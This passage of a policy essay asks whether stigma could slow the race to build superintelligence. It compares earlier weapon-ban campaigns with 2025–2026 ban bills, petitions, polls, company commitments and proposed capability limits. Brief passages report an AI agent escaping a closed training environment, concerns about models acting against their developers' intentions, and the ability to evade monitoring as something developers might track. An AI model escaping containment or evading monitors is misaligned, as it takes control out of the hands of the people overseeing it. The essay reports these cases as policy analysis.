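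In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter studies an earlier stage, asking why some issues attract global attention and others do not. Much depends on gatekeepers, large and respected organizations whose choices other groups follow. In disarmament these are mainly the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. After they took up small arms, international talks followed, but there were no similar talks on depleted uranium ammunition, which they neglected.

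That pattern may exaggerate the gatekeepers' power, since they could be choosing causes that already look promising. Their staff also move between organizations and promote issues they know well, so a cause may succeed partly because the right person changed jobs. Still, when a gatekeeper adopts a campaign, other groups can see that it is serious. When Human Rights Watch published a full report on killer robots, Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, took the report as a sign that the organization meant to lead a broad coalition. The subject reached the UN within a year, but thirteen years of campaigning have not produced a treaty.

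Champion states matter most when great powers refuse to cooperate. Canada and Norway each announced a process with a deadline and let opponents stay away. Austria, Brazil and others have led the diplomacy on autonomous weapons, but before the November conference they kept working through a forum where their opponents had a veto. Whether states become champions also depends on luck. Price notes that left-of-centre governments came to power across the Western democracies in the 1990s and wonders whether the landmine treaty belonged to an unusual period.

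Military dissenters can challenge the claim that soldiers need a weapon. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the Gulf War, publicly told President Clinton that a landmine ban would be "militarily responsible". Clinton still refused to sign the treaty, but his officials could no longer say that military experts all agreed with them. That December about sixty retired generals and admirals from several countries, including George Lee Butler, a former commander of the American nuclear forces, called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state followed their advice, perhaps because retired officers can't offer a government another way to deter a nuclear attack.

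There is less evidence that financiers make much difference. Price cites the finding that campaigns do better against companies whose products are vulnerable to reputational damage. Arms makers sell mainly to governments, which care about price and performance, so investors have less influence over these companies than shoppers have over a clothing brand. For Textron, blocked exports probably mattered more than investors did.

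### Seven campaigns compared

The table compares efforts to ban seven kinds of weapon. The ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Condition | Biological (1972) | Chemical (1993) | Blinding lasers (1995) | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear (2017) | Autonomous (since 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Few | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few |
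| Definable object | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Modest military value | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Available substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Older norm to graft onto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Forum without a veto | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Violations outsiders can see | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
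| Result | Treaty, then a secret Soviet programme | Treaty; members destroyed declared stocks | Treaty that includes the great powers | Treaty without the United States, Russia or China | Treaty without the United States, Russia or China | Treaty without any nuclear-armed state | No treaty |

A relevant norm already existed in all five cases where at least some owners agreed to give up the weapon. The bans on chemical and biological weapons built on the Geneva Protocol, and the laser ban applied an old rule against causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could appeal to the same laws of war, but the nuclear powers have long maintained that these laws don't rule out every use of the bomb. The principle that a human must control each attack is newer, and governments have not yet made it a separate legal rule.

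In the same five cases, the weapon had modest military value or its owners had some substitute. For instance, the United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Substitutes matter partly because they let a government change its policy without admitting that the country is less safe. Militaries could replace an autonomous drone with a remotely piloted one, but the piloted drone needs more people and a radio link that the enemy can jam.

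Visible victims help, but the great powers supported the treaties banning blinding lasers and biological weapons even though neither weapon had victims whom the public knew well. Victims probably matter more when a campaign has to overcome resistance. Similarly, a forum without a veto helps only if some state would otherwise veto the treaty. Supporters of the nuclear ban used such a forum to get their treaty, but it does not bind the states that refused to join.

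Governments signed treaties largely regardless of whether outsiders could see violations. Visibility mattered afterwards, because the Soviet Union could expand its biological programme in secret. A treaty also seems to depend less on a clearly definable target than campaigners might think. The chemical and biological treaties cover materials with innocent uses, so they prohibit them based on what the owner intends to do with them, which makes a treaty harder to check but does not prevent one.

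These patterns are suggestive at best. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and we have only seven cases. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The table also leaves out weapons such as depleted uranium ammunition, whose opponents never attracted enough support for a major campaign.

### Does stigma win only against expendable weapons?

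A weapon's military value correlates with campaign outcomes more closely than almost any other factor in the table. This supports a common objection that these campaigns succeed only when governments can easily give up the weapon. The campaign for a nuclear ban had most of the other advantages but did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

The objection becomes circular if we call a weapon expendable because governments gave it up, since no campaign could then count against it. We should instead judge a weapon's value by what armies bought, used and tried to keep before the campaign succeeded. By that standard, cluster munitions were not expendable to Britain in 2006, because it had used them in two recent wars and was trying to keep some of them. The United States also opposed a ban on blinding lasers before it supported one, though the ban was narrow and allowed most of the lasers it wanted.

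Stigma may have mattered even if the only governments that gave up a weapon were those that valued it little. Suppose ten governments value a weapon at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and after a campaign, owning it brings a loss of standing that each counts as 4.5. The four governments that value the weapon at 4 or less give it up, and the other six keep it. All ten would have kept it without the campaign, although critics would be right that only governments with little need for it gave it up.

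To tell whether stigma had an effect, we need to know whether governments would have given up the weapon anyway. Britain had long defended its cluster munitions, which suggests that it would not have given them up in 2008 without the stigma. The evidence that stigma had an effect is weaker for blinding lasers, because few armies seem to have wanted them badly.

Price considers a related worry, that activism may work best where the world needs it least, since it relies on leaders who care about their reputations. As a counterexample, he discusses Matthew Evangelista's research on Soviet scientists who worked with foreign colleagues for limits on missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces. The Soviet government was hard for activists to reach, but Evangelista found that those who gained access could have great influence. None of these military programmes was expendable. However,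 the scientists mainly persuaded leaders that restraint was in their interest, rather than shaming them.

The objection therefore seems right that stigma has limits, but wrong if it means that stigma has no effect. In the example, a campaign could sway the government that values the weapon at 10 only by more than doubling the stigma or by convincing it that the weapon is worth less. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide their place in the world probably place a similarly high value on it. Campaigners against landmines tried both approaches, showing the public what mines did to people and showing generals how little mines had helped in past wars.

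## Is the AI race losing legitimacy?

By the end of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and legislators in Washington and London had proposed banning superintelligence. The companies building frontier AI had lost very little as a result. Disapproval can slow a race only when people act on it, for example when engineers refuse jobs or investors take their money elsewhere. Until then, the loss of standing (k in the two-developer example) stays close to zero, however many people disapprove.

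Critics have attacked the goal of building superintelligence, the claim that America must beat China to it, and the people who do the work.

### Calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Beatrice Fihn, who used to lead the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, also signed. More than 100,000 people have since added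 their names.

The two conditions make the statement easier to sign but weaker as a source of stigma, because an AI company can respond that it is already working to make superintelligence safe. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Campaigners against landmines, by contrast, refused to make an exception even for "smart" mines.

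A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including former leaders of Ireland and Italy, had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The organizers, led by the French Center for AI Safety, endorsed no particular list, but their examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorization. They also wanted strong enforcement and suggested an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they were not relying on stigma to replace verification. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

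The organizers left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most heads of state and organizations from signing, and wrote about losing meaningful human control instead. It seems that in 2025 a politician could still lose more standing by warning that AI might kill everyone than by supporting the race to build it.

A year later, politicians were less cautious. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament put forward bills to ban superintelligence.

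| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP |
| Meaning of superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or evade the authorities |
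| Less advanced systems | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department sets rules | Monitoring and restriction of precursors |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Fines or prison |
| Action abroad | International agreements and export controls | A duty to seek a global ban |
| Status | Unveiled on 23 September, without a bill number | Introduced on 8 September; opposed by the government |

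The American definition is very broad. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include systems that merely "match" human performance or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar first announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban might cover a product already in use. The new department's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence.

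Both bills tie the ban to older ideas about national security. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their bill to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and said Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign. In his commentary for RUSI, a former British defence secretary compares the threat to nuclear war. The landmine campaign appealed mainly to sympathy for civilians. An appeal to security may suit AI better, because it uses the main argument for racing, national security, to oppose the race.

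Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the American one "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will expire if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that even the sympathetic head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for "a more measured approach", while praising Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously. Two other members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a much milder Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

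Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law in Britain (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Still, more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused but was considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

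The British activity is less widespread than it looks, because one campaign group, ControlAI, was behind much of it. ControlAI drafted the bill and published the letter, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked it for its support when he opened a January debate on an international moratorium, according to Hansard (2026). The bill, the letter and the debate are therefore not independent signs that opinion is changing. This is no reason to dismiss the movement, since the landmine campaign also began with a few organizations.

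On 30 November Burnham went further than his government had before. He said that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that includes openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The plan doesn't ban anything, but if a company builds a system that its own staff cannot reliably control, critics could hold Burnham to his principle, as they held President Clinton to his 1994 speech on landmines.

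### Is there a race to win?

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", says the United States is racing for "global dominance" and promises to remove regulations that get in the way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many similar statements from officials and lobbyists. For example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully share human aims. Technology lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has also warned against falling behind China, so the idea has support in both parties.

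Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The White House plan compares it to the space race, which the United States could win by landing on the Moon. In AI, a country that gets ahead can stay ahead only for a while, unless it uses its advantage to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They think officials who want that should say so openly.

They also argue that a leader's progress speeds up its rivals. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's outputs.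 Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

If this is right, American restraint would slow China down too. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but these depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. They expect AI to spread more easily because so much of it is ideas and software.

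Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. An AI that could design its successor might widen its developer's lead faster than rivals could copy it. They reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity would limit growth. But they wrote in May 2026. Six months later, after talking to the government's AI Security Institute and company leaders, Burnham warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. That makes a lasting lead more plausible than it seemed when they wrote. It also strengthens their safety warning, which compares racing to superintelligence before anyone can control it to running toward a brick wall.

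Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, draws a different lesson from the space race. In *AI Needs You* (2024), she points out that the rivals also negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and stops countries from claiming the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it two years before the Moon landing, which shows that rivals can cooperate before one of them has won. But the treaty left both countries free to race to the Moon, so it is a better precedent for limiting what countries do with AI than for slowing its development.

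These critics mostly try to change beliefs about the prize rather than make racing shameful. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, and they want the country to lead by making AI safer and more reliable. The critics have not persuaded President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He did not need to defend racing as a regrettable necessity, as a government would need to if its rivals and voters considered it shameful.

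### Shaming the people who build it

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that a moral backlash could slow AI more than regulation would. He expected the backlash to start over visible harms, such as lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent attacks. If the public came to see AI research as evil, he argued, talented people would leave the field and investors would avoid it. Suppliers, landlords and even friends might stay away too. Miller took no position then on whether this would be good, but he has since defended deliberately stigmatizing developers, as long as the movement remains peaceful.

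He argues that people who thought building AGI was evil would watch for it among their colleagues and neighbours and report it, much as they might report human trafficking. Strong stigma would then raise the chance of detection (q) as well as the loss of standing (k). This could work for a company with thousands of employees, but probably much less well for a military laboratory whose staff believed they were protecting their country, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

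Critics of Miller's idea argue that moral condemnation backfires when only a small minority tries it. Calling someone evil forces onlookers to choose between the accuser and the accused, and most will side with whoever seems normal. The critics say disapproval deters meat-eating in parts of India, where most people share the norm, while militant vegans in other countries mostly annoy people. They add that the public relies on AI scientists to judge whether the danger is real, so campaigners who attack those scientists could lose their most credible witnesses. They would rather criticize chief executives than ordinary researchers.

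Miller replies that people worried about AI are already the majority but don't know it. On this view, campaigners mainly need to publicize how many people agree with them, because people are more willing to condemn something when they expect others to join in. That is plausible, and by late 2026 surveys had made the majority much more visible. But Miller's proposal depends on many people thinking that a neighbour who works at Google is a bad person, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without thinking that.

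Another objection is that stigma would drive away the most careful staff first, just as Scott Alexander worries it would stop the most careful companies. Miller thinks careful people inside the companies have had little influence anyway, because commercial incentives overwhelm their good intentions. He also observes that researchers in fields with a long history of controversy, such as behavioural genetics, have developed thick skins. He infers that AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would be easier to shame. But his observation also suggests that those who stayed through years of hostility would be the ones who cared least what others thought.

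Staff who leave can still have influence. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a disaster scenario that Vice President JD Vance read. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo's group now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, through a slowdown that the United States and China would verify.

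### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. No comparable group of landmine makers ever asked governments to slow their industry.

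Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

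Critics of Amodei's plan disagree about what is wrong with it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar replied, "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and that safety experts warned Amodei's law would still allow dangerous progress. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

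Sacks's charge is partly plausible, since large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor. But the waiting period would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic itself. A simpler explanation is that the leading companies see themselves in a trust dilemma and would accept a delay if it applied to their rivals too. Fair or not, the charge may be effective because it makes a warning about AI look like a sales tactic. It will do the most damage to campaigners who rely most on company leaders as witnesses.

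Employees can also support regulation of their company without being ashamed to work there. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could sign it while agreeing with their own chief executives and keeping their jobs. A few employees went further and endorsed the Sanders bill, which would ban what their employers are trying to build. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements are among the clearest signs that a norm against superintelligence is forming among the people who could build it.

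### What people tell pollsters

Surveys of Americans agree that most are uneasy, but they ask about different things.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether to develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% said no |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | The current state of unregulated development | 5% supported it |
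| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | The possibility that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and published the results with its statement on superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who did not choose unregulated development. Some of them may want a well-regulated American company to win the race, and others may have had no opinion. The AP-NORC result is better evidence, because it comes from a pollster with no campaign to promote and includes majorities of both parties.

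None of these questions mentioned a tradeoff. Support might fall if they mentioned slower medical progress or a Chinese lead, much as support for avoiding nuclear weapons fell in survey experiments when the weapons offered a military advantage. It also takes little to be "somewhat concerned", and people can feel that way about many things that never affect how they vote.

Some of the strongest hostility to AI concerns its local effects. Another AP-NORC poll, which Cappelletti describes, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. People also worry about what data centres do to the places around them. But a company could address much of this concern without slowing down, for example by building cleaner power plants.

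Opinion also varies by region. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The gap is especially wide between the two leading competitors, China and the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese figure probably overstates national enthusiasm, because Ipsos's online sample there is wealthier and more urban than average, and some people may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The question was also about everyday products, so the answers reveal little about Chinese views on superintelligence.

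Even so, with a gap this large, public disapproval would probably weigh more heavily on American developers than on Chinese ones. China's leaders have adopted some of the critics' language, though. *AI Bill* (2026), from the small British culture publication Stanisland Magazine, reports that President Xi Jinping spoke at a conference in Shanghai of AI always remaining under human control. It also quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who condemned both "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" in response to Amodei's September essay. Such statements are easy to make, and the spokesman was probably criticizing American policy rather than the race itself. But Xi and Burnham have now endorsed almost the same principle, which gives diplomats a starting point.

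### Has anyone paid a price?

If superintelligence were becoming shameful, companies would probably avoid the word, much as Textron called its cluster bomb a "sensor-fuzed weapon". Instead, AI companies have used it to recruit. In 2025 Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs and reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team that November, less than a month after the statement calling for a prohibition. Trump told the United Nations in 2026 that he preferred to call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

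Investors and customers also continue to fund and use AI. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told shareholders to expect about $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, much of it on AI data centres. In October 2025, the month the statement appeared, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast must also be using it.

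OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing stronger models in November 2026. But OpenAI said that month that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back. If the companies do slow down, fear is a more likely cause than stigma, because many of their employees reportedly doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

Companies have also cited the race as a reason for dropping promises. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. This was stigma in the full sense, because Google lost staff and business. In February 2025 Google removed the promise, and its executives explained that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. The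 employees' disapproval had changed the company's behaviour for about seven years, until Google could cite competition as an acceptable reason to change back.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models in February 2026, partly because it did not want to stop while its rivals carried on. Both companies explained these changes openly, so they apparently expected people to accept competition as a reason.

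AI companies have also made new commitments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, nearly the same access as its own employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. These arrangements should make dangerous behaviour easier to detect and give critics better evidence if the companies break their word, but neither requires a company to slow down.

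The opposition that has cost developers most is probably local. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, found that opponents had blocked or delayed $98 billion in American data centre projects between late March and June 2025. Residents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and few were trying to prevent superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders tried to connect the two causes in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres to protect "the safety of humanity", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such an alliance could bring critics of superintelligence the support of people who already know how to stop a building project, but it could also end when a company offers to pay for its own power or builds in another county.

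## What stands between stigma and a slower AI race?

The AI that people fear most develops gradually out of AI they find useful. The same model might help a doctor read scans, a criminal break into a bank's computers and its developer build a stronger model. Campaigners can't easily stigmatize the AI people fear if nobody can say where it begins.

### Where would the line be?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behavior well enough.

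At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its "loss" is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would be a minimum score for new models.

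Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a broader proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

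Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. The table shows four OpenAI models, with figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

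| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Limiting only pretraining might also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that different companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies split text into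 pieces differently and train on different data.

A perplexity limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability scores rose about half as fast among downloadable models with the same perplexity as among the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true at the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would be, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. But even a somewhat smaller slowdown would give researchers and governments valuable time.

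A rule can also work without marking exactly where danger begins. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but a speed limit lets everyone see who is breaking the rule. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the most useful of these to campaigners, because people don't need technical knowledge to see what is wrong with a machine that its makers can't monitor.

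Altman and Brockman have also given critics a principle to hold them to. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But nobody has set a limit, so OpenAI can't be seen to break one.

### Can something profitable and admired become shameful?

By 2008 few governments gained admiration by owning cluster munitions, but leading in AI brings money and status. On 29 September 2026 President Trump gathered the heads of the largest American AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) says the agreement is not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating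 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres and officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). The event where the companies promised to take precautions also celebrated them for building the technology.

Even in its proposal for limits, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and argues that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. No cluster munitions producer on PAX's list could have called for limits on its product and still expected admiration for making more.

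*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with earlier arms control on eight points, including strategic value, reputational costs and the availability of substitutes. It concludes that the conditions that helped governments control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are all weaker for AI. As evidence, it cites Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed how to regulate such weapons. But armies already at war are among the competitors least likely to hold back. The paper also cites low barriers to entry as an obstacle to controlling AI. Barriers are low for many uses of AI, but not at the frontier, where a developer needs thousands of expensive chips.

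Scientific prestige can disappear quickly. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and became famous. Cloning a person was the obvious next step and would have made history, but within two weeks President Clinton banned federal funding for it. That November UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organization, declared that countries should not permit reproductive cloning, and two months later nineteen European countries signed a binding ban. The few people who announced plans to clone a baby became notorious. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had succeeded but never produced evidence. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

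Most of this happened without inspections or a global treaty. France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001, but the talks broke down because some governments, including the United States, also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The same technique could produce embryos for research or for a pregnancy, so negotiators faced a version of AI's definition problem. The stigma against cloning babies survived their disagreement because everyone could tell when a doctor had done it. Biologists could also still earn prestige by cloning animals and studying stem cells. Campaigners against superintelligence might similarly do better if researchers could still be proud of building useful AI.

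But cloning was much easier to give up than AI would be. No government feared that a rival with cloned babies would dominate the world, and few investors expected to make much money from them. Dolly was also the only live lamb from 277 attempts, so scientists had good reason to fear miscarriages and deformities. The cloning case shows that prestige can vanish, but we can't infer from it what happens when profit and national power are also at stake.

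The British slave trade is a better test of whether stigma can overcome profit. Abolitionists made a rich and respectable business shameful, and Parliament banned it in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Stigma can therefore defeat a profitable industry, even in a powerful country with commercial rivals. However, Britain also used its navy to stop and search ships off the coast of Africa, and its diplomats pressed other governments to give up the trade.

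### A campaign without its worst victims

Nobody has built superintelligence, so campaigners can describe the harm it might do but have no survivors who can testify to it. Governments sometimes act before much harm has occurred, as they did when they banned blinding lasers. Scientists have done so too. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, although none had made anyone ill. Laboratories largely complied until the United States issued safety guidelines in 1976. But the scientists asked only for a short pause in a few kinds of experiment, and most laboratories depended on a public funder that supported the pause.

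Some people expect an AI accident to create the victims that a campaign to stigmatize the AI race now lacks. The history of nuclear testing suggests that the public reaction might restrict the race without stopping it. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force, and radioactive ash fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. One of them died that September. The accident helped start a worldwide movement against nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They kept testing underground, and the arms race continued. The public had turned against fallout, which governments could stop producing without giving up the bomb.

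An AI accident could end the same way, with a narrow rule against whatever caused the harm. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. By November, its chart of pretraining progress included another unreleased model. The pause may have made later training safer, but the company stayed in the race. An accident could even strengthen the case for racing. If an AI system damaged a country's power grid, officials might decide they needed a better AI system to defend the grid.

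Campaigners who wait for an accident also can't choose how large it is. A small accident may look like an ordinary software fault, while a large enough one might leave nobody able to respond. Campaigners could prepare by agreeing beforehand which events should trigger which restrictions, so that companies couldn't treat each incident as a separate fault to repair.

Job losses have far more victims, who can vote and join unions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a halt would also address mass unemployment, so people might support it even if they don't worry about losing control of AI.

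Job losses are a weak reason for a ban on superintelligence. A translator who has lost work to an existing model gets nothing back when a company cancels the next one. Governments could respond with retraining, unemployment benefits or a tax on AI companies, all of which would let the race continue. AI also takes people's jobs because it is useful, whereas landmine injuries did not make mines more valuable to armies. A country that banned AI to protect jobs would also worry about its factories losing business to countries that hadn't. Worried workers could be valuable allies, but a campaign would still need to explain why building superintelligence is wrong even if everyone keeps their income.

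### Would China cheat?

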